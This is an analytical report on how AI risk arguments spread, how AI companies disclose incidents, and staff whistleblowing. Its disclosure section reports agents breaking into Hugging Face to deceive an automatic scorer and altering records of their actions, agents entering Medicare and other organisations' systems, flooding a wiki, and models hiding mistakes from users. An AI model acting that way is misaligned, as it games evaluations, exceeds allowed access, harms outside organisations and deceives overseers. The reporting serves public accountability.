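The H5N1 bird flu virus kills about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Both groups had US government funding and submitted papers to leading journals. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government but could not order the journals to withhold anything, recommended that they publish the conclusions without the methods and the mutations.

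Supporters of redaction argued that a recipe for a pandemic might reach a malicious group or a careless laboratory, and that nobody could withdraw it once it was published. Fouchier replied that health workers tracking the virus in Asia needed to know which mutations to look for. A compromise to give the details only to people with a legitimate need failed because nobody had built a system for deciding who qualified. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a halt to such experiments, which was meant to last sixty days but lasted a year.

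In February, a World Health Organization meeting made up largely of flu specialists favoured publication in full. The American board reconsidered the papers, now revised, in March and approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, complained that the board had heard a one-sided set of experts, most of whom had an interest in the outcome. But unlike in 1945 and 1949, the public knew about the experiments, the recommendation and the vote while it could still make a difference. People without access to the manuscripts could debate whether anyone should do such work, but not whether specific details of the methods were dangerous.

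*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad, under rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons. He applied under protest, received the licence, then sued. A court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without deciding whether a state may require a licence to publish a virology paper.

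## How the AI extinction argument left specialist circles

Scientists publicly argued from the beginning that machines might take control from people, but for about half a century hardly anyone in power acted on the argument. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, set out a version in *Science* in 1960. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes his warning that as machines become more efficient and work at a higher psychological level, the catastrophe of their dominance "comes nearer and nearer". Wiener knew of a draughts program that had learned to beat Arthur Samuel, the engineer who wrote it. He reasoned that a machine can act faster than its operators can follow, so they may discover too late to interfere that they gave it the wrong goal. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has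 no will of its own and carries out only what its programmers intended.

I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, added a reason to expect the change to come quickly. He wrote in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He mostly welcomed this prospect and thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. James Barrat, who wrote a 2013 book on AI risk, reports that Good later thought the word "extinction" should replace "survival".

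Wiener and Good had scientific standing, but neither built an organisation around the question. Good reached a far larger audience indirectly, by advising Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew. Such films made the idea familiar but also easy to dismiss as fiction.

### Forums, effective altruism and a bestseller

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, built a community around the argument. In 2000 he founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first to hasten superintelligence, but he then concluded that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone unless somebody solved alignment first. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a web forum whose users developed much of the field's vocabulary. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent researchers credit his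 essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field. But David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently.

Some early followers later started AI companies. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement before becoming one of its harshest critics, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find funding. Torres added that Sam Altman of OpenAI credits Yudkowsky with interesting many people in artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what human minds do. So the same essays that warned about AGI also made some people want to build it. Torres thinks almost nobody would be discussing AGI without this movement. That is hard to test, since the prospect of profit might have led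 companies into the same race a little later.

Effective altruism, a movement that took shape around Oxford about 2010, supplied a moral argument for ranking extinction prevention above other causes, and later much of the money. Its members look for the donations and careers that do the most good, and began with causes such as malaria nets and deworming. Many then adopted longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, even a tiny reduction in its probability can outrank saving people today. Someone who doubts that anyone can estimate such tiny changes can reject this ranking and still want to prevent extinction.

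Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, gave the argument academic authority. In a 2003 paper he popularised the example of an AI that makes paper clips at the expense of everything else. His *Superintelligence* (2014) combined several claims into one argument. Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. Such a system might behave well until nobody could stop it, and if it had improved fast enough, people would get no second chance. The book became a bestseller, Elon Musk recommended it, and executives and politicians could now cite an Oxford professor instead of an online forum. It contained little evidence about real AI systems, because none then resembled what Bostrom described. Much of the later dispute is over whether systems trained on human writing will pursue goals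 so single-mindedly, and whether they will improve too fast for people to correct them.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, brought the argument into computer science. He founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 and published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, in 2019. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reached the bestseller lists with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 2026 documentary *The AI Doc* includes interviews with heads of AI companies and with people who expect the technology to kill everyone.

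### The community behind the argument

In political science, an epistemic community is a group that uses shared knowledge to advise on policy. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) uses a definition that requires recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and her colleagues, uses a looser definition that requires clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The choice of definition matters because critics doubt that anyone can be an expert on a machine that hasn't been built.

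At a seminar held by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ahmed presented the research as joint work with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. She told Hendrix that they began because the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to effective altruist causes in 2022, and she wanted to see what the money would do for a group that was already tight-knit and well placed. Their stated aim was a "rich analytical description" of the community. They describe how its practices reinforce one another at four sites, but do not measure how many members hold a given belief.

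Web forums and career advice bring people into the field. The study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings on safety papers from the forums. Forecasting gives members dates and probabilities for events that have not happened, which makes the events easier to plan for but can also make a guess look like a measurement. Research papers carry the ideas into computer science, although *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) observed that the field still had no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at larger ones.

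Prize competitions pay outsiders to work on the community's questions. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform the basic assumptions about AI at Bankman-Fried's foundation. The largest prizes were for moving the foundation's probability estimates a long way in either direction, so a sceptic could have won, but the foundation had chosen the questions. After Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt, Beckstead told entrants that payment was very unlikely and suggested a similar contest at another funder, Open Philanthropy.

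Ahmed found that some computer science professors had taken the foundation's money to buy time out of teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. When a philosopher asked whether the community discloses its funding, as researchers paid by the tobacco industry do, Ahmed answered that she and some colleagues had seen people on the forums advise one another not to mention a link with effective altruism.

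The study is good evidence of how recruitment and funding work, but weaker evidence that the community is unusually closed, because Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to look closely at parallel groups, such as researchers on present-day AI harms. Their own paper appeared in a journal issue whose contributors reviewed one another's work, after several of them had struggled to publish criticism of the industry elsewhere. Ahmed has since interviewed alignment researchers, and the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) announced preliminary findings using the phrase "epistemic monoculture".

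### Donors, and research outside the journals

US government research agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so donors who fear the technology pay for most of the nonprofit work. The online publication Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and individuals working on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend another $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and he wondered which other views this spending crowds out.

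Staff move between AI companies, nonprofits and government. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later took charge of safety at the US government's AI testing centre. When a company's safety team, a nonprofit evaluator and a government adviser agree, they may therefore not have reached their views independently, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

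Much of the research appears on preprint servers, on LessWrong or on its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify for membership. Critics say a small group is checking its own work. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models rediscover old methods because they ignore the established conferences. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming" with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers read too much into what the animals did. They take the risk seriously, but they worry that people who already expect rogue AI will over-interpret a model's odd behaviour.

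Defenders answer that ordinary review is too slow and often bad. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. So many overworked reviewers now hand papers to ChatGPT that a leading machine-learning conference has condemned the practice. Researchers all over machine learning also post their papers before review. These are fair reasons for skipping the journals, but they leave open who should check the work instead. And when Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, some gave reasons unrelated to speed, such as that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, or that they didn't know how to write such papers.

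There is limited evidence on how well alignment research gets checked. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. With a sample that small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent, and a paper announcing a new result can rarely cite a replication of it. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations in substance.

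Peer review doesn't guarantee rigour. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases for articles on AI and existential risk, found 233 and kept 81. All 81 had passed peer review, but Bareis and colleagues found bold and often unsupported claims in them, including definitions of AI that assumed consciousness. The study excluded the blogs, books and preprints where most of the argument takes place, so its results don't show whether that writing is better or worse.

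### Four open letters

An open letter can spread an argument beyond a specialist community in a day, because readers who can't judge the argument can recognise the signatories' names. The Future of Life Institute organised three of the four main letters, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the other. Company employees also issued an open letter in July 2026.

| Letter | What it asked for | Who signed | What followed |
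|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research to make AI "robust and beneficial" | AI researchers from universities and companies, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk | Musk gave $10 million for research grants |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak | No leading company paused |
| May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction, with no specific measure | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The president of the European Commission quoted it in full |
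| October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met | Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, politicians of left and right | No government has enacted a prohibition |

The heads of the leading AI companies signed open letters that committed them to nothing specific, but did not sign those that would have stopped their work. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed in 2015 and in May 2023, but not in March 2023 or October 2025. Organisers therefore have to choose between making a demand with consequences and getting signatures from the people who could carry it out. Elon Musk is an exception, though he signed the March 2023 call for a pause in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company.

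The 2015 letter mostly praised the benefits of AI and mentioned only "potential pitfalls", so even Yann LeCun could sign it. The tone of the March 2023 letter was quite different. Bareis and colleagues quote its passage on nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Anyone could add a name online, and false signatures appeared, including one for Xi Jinping. According to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), Silicon Valley did not heed the letter. But it got wide publicity, and the next letter, two months later, also made the news.

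The Center for AI Safety cut its *Statement on AI Risk* to 22 words. Signatories endorsed "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not have to accept a probability, a date, a mechanism or a remedy, so someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could sign alongside someone who put it at one in two. In the preamble, the Center said it wanted to create common knowledge, so that people who worried in private would learn how many others did too. A forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of views that people can voice without seeming extreme.

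The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that it released the text after convincing major industry figures to go public. Its website divides signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", with Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in the first group and Altman in the second. Other signatories lent weight to the comparison with nuclear war, including Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for modelling nuclear winter, and Martin Hellman, whose cryptography had once alarmed the National Security Agency. The list is strong evidence that concern had spread well beyond the forums. It is weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because expertise in neural networks or climate doesn't give anyone a record of forecasting extinction.

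The Center for AI Safety strengthened the statement when publicising it. The signatories had said that the risk deserved priority alongside nuclear war, but the headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a claim about the risk's size, putting it "on Scale with Nuclear War". That headline credited "Top AI Scientists", while the German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) put the executives first. The Los Angeles Times asked in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The executives' involvement made the statement more newsworthy but also gave readers a reason to distrust it.

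In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute sought a wider range of supporters for a statement opposing the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the day of release, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon put the total above 50,000. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement did not specify who would certify the consensus or how to measure the buy-in, so a government that wanted to adopt it would have had to decide both.

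The wider list also addressed a weakness that Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes: a technical community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety into political action.

### The May 2023 sentence in Brussels' policy

On 13 September 2023, fifteen weeks after the Center released its one-sentence statement, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read it word for word to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts", so members of parliament heard it as the judgement of a profession. She did not mention that the Center, a campaigning nonprofit, had drafted it and gathered the signatures.

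She then proposed a global framework based on "guardrails, governance and guiding innovation". The new part was an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. She wanted scientists, technology companies and independent experts on it, reporting on AI's benefits as well as its risks. ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, led its report with this panel and mentioned extinction further down.

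Bareis and colleagues cite the speech as a sign that the story of catastrophic AI already shapes policy. They also cite a California safety bill that the Center helped draft, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Von der Leyen's speech shows that the statement had become respectable enough for the head of the EU executive to repeat, but it is harder to find a decision that the statement changed. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before anyone signed the statement. The other measure von der Leyen announced that day was to open Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models.

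## What AI companies publish and what they keep secret

AI companies publish a good deal of the evidence they have about their models, but they mostly choose what to include. In the summer of 2026, several took weeks or months to tell the public that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

### What outsiders can read

When a leading company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tested capabilities, its risks and the safeguards around it. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, for example, includes results from two public tests of whether a model can find previously unknown software flaws.

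Companies also publish safety frameworks, in which they state in advance what dangers they will look for and how they will respond. OpenAI wrote one of these, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, specifically to meet legal obligations. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The severe harms it lists include any single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. California law uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. These figures are far below the toll of a pandemic, so a company can report on "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense and say little about extinction.

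After something goes wrong, a company may publish an incident report, and sometimes it lets outsiders investigate. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published an incident report and asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents behaved, giving them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning.

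On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to a test they were taking. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, found that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained improperly. Trying to deceive the scorer is probably a more worrying sign than stealing answers, and readers of OpenAI's first account would not have known about the deception.

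But OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to review only 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack began in May. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI admitted that it had missed earlier signals, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. Readers therefore still depend mostly on OpenAI to learn whether it should have caught the problem sooner, which is the most awkward question for the company. Forlini also noticed that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents.

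Outsiders usually can't find out what data a company used to train a model, how much computing power it used, or what people do with the model after release. They also don't see the meetings in which staff argue over whether a model is safe enough. Training data affects how one should read a safety test, because if the test questions were in the data, the model may answer from memory rather than by solving the problems.

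Unreleased models are the largest gap in what AI companies publish. Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, but the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The public might never have heard of it without the attack.

### A falling transparency score

The most systematic attempt to measure what AI companies disclose is an annual index run from Stanford University. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and the tests for them; and 36 cover its distribution and use. The team asked each company for a report on its practices, gathered public information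 itself on six companies, and gave companies a chance to clarify.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that those two companies shared no information about their models' risks or the steps they take to reduce them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

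The companies' behaviour probably changed less than the drop from 58 to 41 suggests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy, and it also scored four companies for the first time, including the two at the bottom. The rise in 2024 was also partly due to method, because companies could for the first time publish new information in reports written for the index. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

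The total score is a limited guide to what companies disclose about catastrophic risk, because a company gets credit for disclosing how much water it used in training, just as it does for disclosing its risk tests. IBM's 95 therefore doesn't mean that outsiders know nearly everything they would need to know about dangerous capabilities. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish the results of risk tests but often give too little detail for anyone else to repeat them, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

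### How long the public waited in 2026

Disclosure lag is the time from an incident, or from its discovery, to the day the public learns of it. The two starting points can give very different lags. The Medicare dates in the table are in Australian time.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
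| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from their own monitoring | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September | 24 September | The Australian government |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic could reach | 30 July | Anthropic |
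| Google model enters three companies' systems | May | Late July | Google has given no date | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |

Hugging Face detected an attack on its systems and published a notice without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI took three more days to discover that its own agents were the attackers, and it told the public within a day of finding out.

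That announcement led Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) a week later. Anthropic disclosed the incidents soon after discovering them, but at least three months after the first one occurred in April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. According to Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. This sequence is good evidence that disclosure has a practical use, because one company's report led another to find incidents it had missed.

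The Medicare case was slower at nearly every step. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching medical spending when it got into non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a retrospective review of billions of runs. Four weeks later it emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, at an address meant for tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am, and staff read it about a day and a half later.

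The government then took two weeks to tell the public. It spent some of that time confirming the flaw and taking the portal offline. But the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until 19 September, and the day before, an official had written that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach, he criticised OpenAI's delay in notifying the government. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The announcement came 97 days after the agent's entry.

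A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said it had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had since learned that it is better to tell people early with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, but the public has heard about only a few of them.

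In late July, the security firm Irregular told Google that the company's Gemini model had got into three companies' networks during a test Irregular ran. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google first chose not to publish this because Gemini had done no damage, and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers report security weaknesses to an organisation. The comparison is weak, because companies that run bounties invite people to test their systems and these three had not. Google told the three businesses and federal authorities, but it confirmed the incidents publicly only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* dates the confirmation to Friday, 18 September. Sabin (2026) points out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security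 testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the only AI companies without a disclosed security lapse. That record was not evidence of better safety, because Google had known about the breaches since late July.

In another case, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective revealed on 4 September that OpenAI agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that hardly anyone had edited for ten years. They pieced the episode together from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public. The company said it had treated the posts as a research finding about model behaviour, but the Hugging Face case as a security incident. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode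 for weeks.

OpenAI responded on 16 September with a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and six first reports. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then investigate and decide whether it warrants disclosure. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists targets of six business days for cases ready to publish and 12 for those needing a minor investigation, with no fixed time for complex ones. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore sets no deadline for disclosing the kind of incident the public would most want to hear about.

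The first reports were also slow to appear. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists cases that OpenAI had discovered on 25 May, 16 weeks before it published them. In another case, several instances of a model in training had put instructions in their own summaries to hide mistakes from the user. OpenAI warned that the reports describe single cases and don't show how often such things happen.

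### What the law requires, and who sees the result

Since January 2026, California has required companies to report some incidents to the state. No federal law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents, and US legislation requires almost no disclosure of them to the public. Fortune (2026) was therefore not quite right when it wrote in early September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose them.

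California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They can cut material to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of material they cut, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

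Some safety information goes to officials but not to the public. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries give officials information that system cards leave out. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

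The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and most of it requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, since the agents altered records of their own actions, but the Medicare breach probably wouldn't. The public would learn of any report OpenAI filed with California only if the company chose to disclose it.

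New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. California allows 15 days, so a developer could have to report the same incident to both states on different deadlines. Illinois's SB 315 has its own publication and reporting requirements.

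The European Union's AI Act goes further on training data by requiring every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers must also keep technical documentation, including the amount of computing power used. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, but the public can't. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". It sets no specific deadline. The deadlines Fortune gives, 15 days or two for the most severe incidents, come from a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

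These reports go to the AI Office and national authorities. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI sent it a report on the wiki incident but would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met any deadline. The Next Web doubts that the code covers the incident, because posts on a dormant wiki are neither a cybersecurity breach nor a serious harm.

A reasonable argument for confidential reporting is that companies may admit more to an official than to a newspaper, and the official can act on it. American aviation has a confidential scheme for pilots to report their own mistakes for the same reason. But citizens who see neither the report nor the response can't judge whether the official did anything. Australia is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would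 welcome such a rule. How much the public learns from the rule will depend on whether it sets a date for publishing the reports.

### The security case for withholding

Companies keep some information secret because it would help an attacker. Anthropic said it would publish one lightly redacted transcript from its three incidents and hold back the others for now to protect the organisations affected. One of those organisations had not yet answered Anthropic's messages, so a full transcript might have shown strangers how to break into an unrepaired system. OpenAI told a software maker about a flaw its models had exploited so that the maker could fix it. The case for secrecy is stronger in biology, where nobody can issue a repair. It also applies to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because a thief could strip out the safeguards.

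Security can justify withholding particular details, often only for a limited time. It doesn't justify hiding that an incident happened, when it happened, or whether the company has told those affected. Hugging Face announced the attack while still reconstructing it, and published a technical account that included code less than two weeks later. Google justified its silence about Gemini by saying there had been no damage, rather than by citing security.

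Security doesn't explain most of the secrecy about training data either. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, which gives every developer a financial reason not to list its sources. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their computing power secret, because a rival could use the figure to estimate their costs. These may be legitimate reasons for secrecy, but a company that calls such secrecy a safety measure is asking for more deference than those reasons deserve.

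Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review in which METR would see all the transcripts, including those the public can't see. The public would still have to trust METR, but METR, unlike Anthropic, didn't build the model.

### Is AI more open than the nuclear programme was?

People often say that AI is being developed in the open, unlike the atomic bomb. The table compares the American nuclear programme during the Second World War and early Cold War with the leading AI companies in 2026.

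| | Nuclear programme | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the work | Secret until August 1945 | Public and advertised, apart from some internal models |
| Technical detail | Secret by law unless the government released it | Each company decides; some release model weights, and most withhold training data |
| Risk assessments | Secret while officials were making the decision | Published in summary, usually at release, and hard to repeat |
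| Dissent | The Army classified the scientists' objections | Staff resign and speak publicly, though contracts can restrain them |
| Who decides | The president and a small circle of officials | Mostly company executives |
| Penalty for disclosure | Prison, and in the gravest cases death | Dismissal or a lawsuit; prosecution for stealing trade secrets |

AI is clearly the more open case on most rows. In 1945 nobody outside the project could object to the Trinity test. Today the public can read a company's own account of how its models might cause mass deaths, and a researcher who thinks his employer is risking people's lives can say so the day he resigns.

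The public knows much more about AI than it did about the atomic bomb, but it has less formal control over the people in charge. The officials who ran the bomb project worked for an elected president, and after the war Congress could change who controlled the work. The executives who decide whether to train a more capable AI model answer to boards and investors.

It is also easy to be more open than a secret wartime weapons project. Jacob Steinhardt, of the research nonprofit Transluce, said after the wiki incident that AI should meet the standards of other high-risk scientific research. AI looks closed compared with recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. Biologists then published their results and paused the riskiest experiments until there were rules, whereas AI companies run risky experiments on models that outsiders can't examine.

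Outsiders still depend heavily on evidence that leaves a company to find out what its AI has done, as they did with fallout. The German wiki had a public edit history and Hugging Face had its own server logs, so people independent of OpenAI could describe what its agents had done. Nobody outside had a record of the models that hid their mistakes during training, and OpenAI could have kept those cases secret.

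## How warnings by company staff reach the public

Some information that AI companies keep private becomes public because an employee discloses it. Staff see incidents first, hear what managers say in private, and can tell when a system card leaves out something important. Whether they speak depends partly on what they could lose by doing so.

### What an employee stands to lose

AI companies usually make new staff sign a confidentiality agreement, and anyone who breaks it risks dismissal or a lawsuit. The companies also pay researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them by staying for a set time. Someone who resigns normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. If the company isn't listed on a stock exchange, even vested shares are hard to sell until it arranges a sale. Critics must also expect attacks on their motives and competence, some from people who might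 otherwise have hired them.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers included a promise never to criticise the company. Departing employees who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose shares that had already vested. The papers also forbade them to reveal that the promise existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who didn't criticise OpenAI was content or had been silenced.

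Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the clause allowing it to. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. In July Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had contained promises not to criticise it, and said it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns. A threat as large as OpenAI's can keep people quiet even if the company never carried it out.

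### Whom the law protects

Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, but an AI company can take a risk that alarms its own staff without breaking the law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using contracts to suppress criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about a risk after other channels have failed. This last request was the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide both whether the risk was serious and whether the channels had failed. Six of the thirteen withheld their names,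 including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

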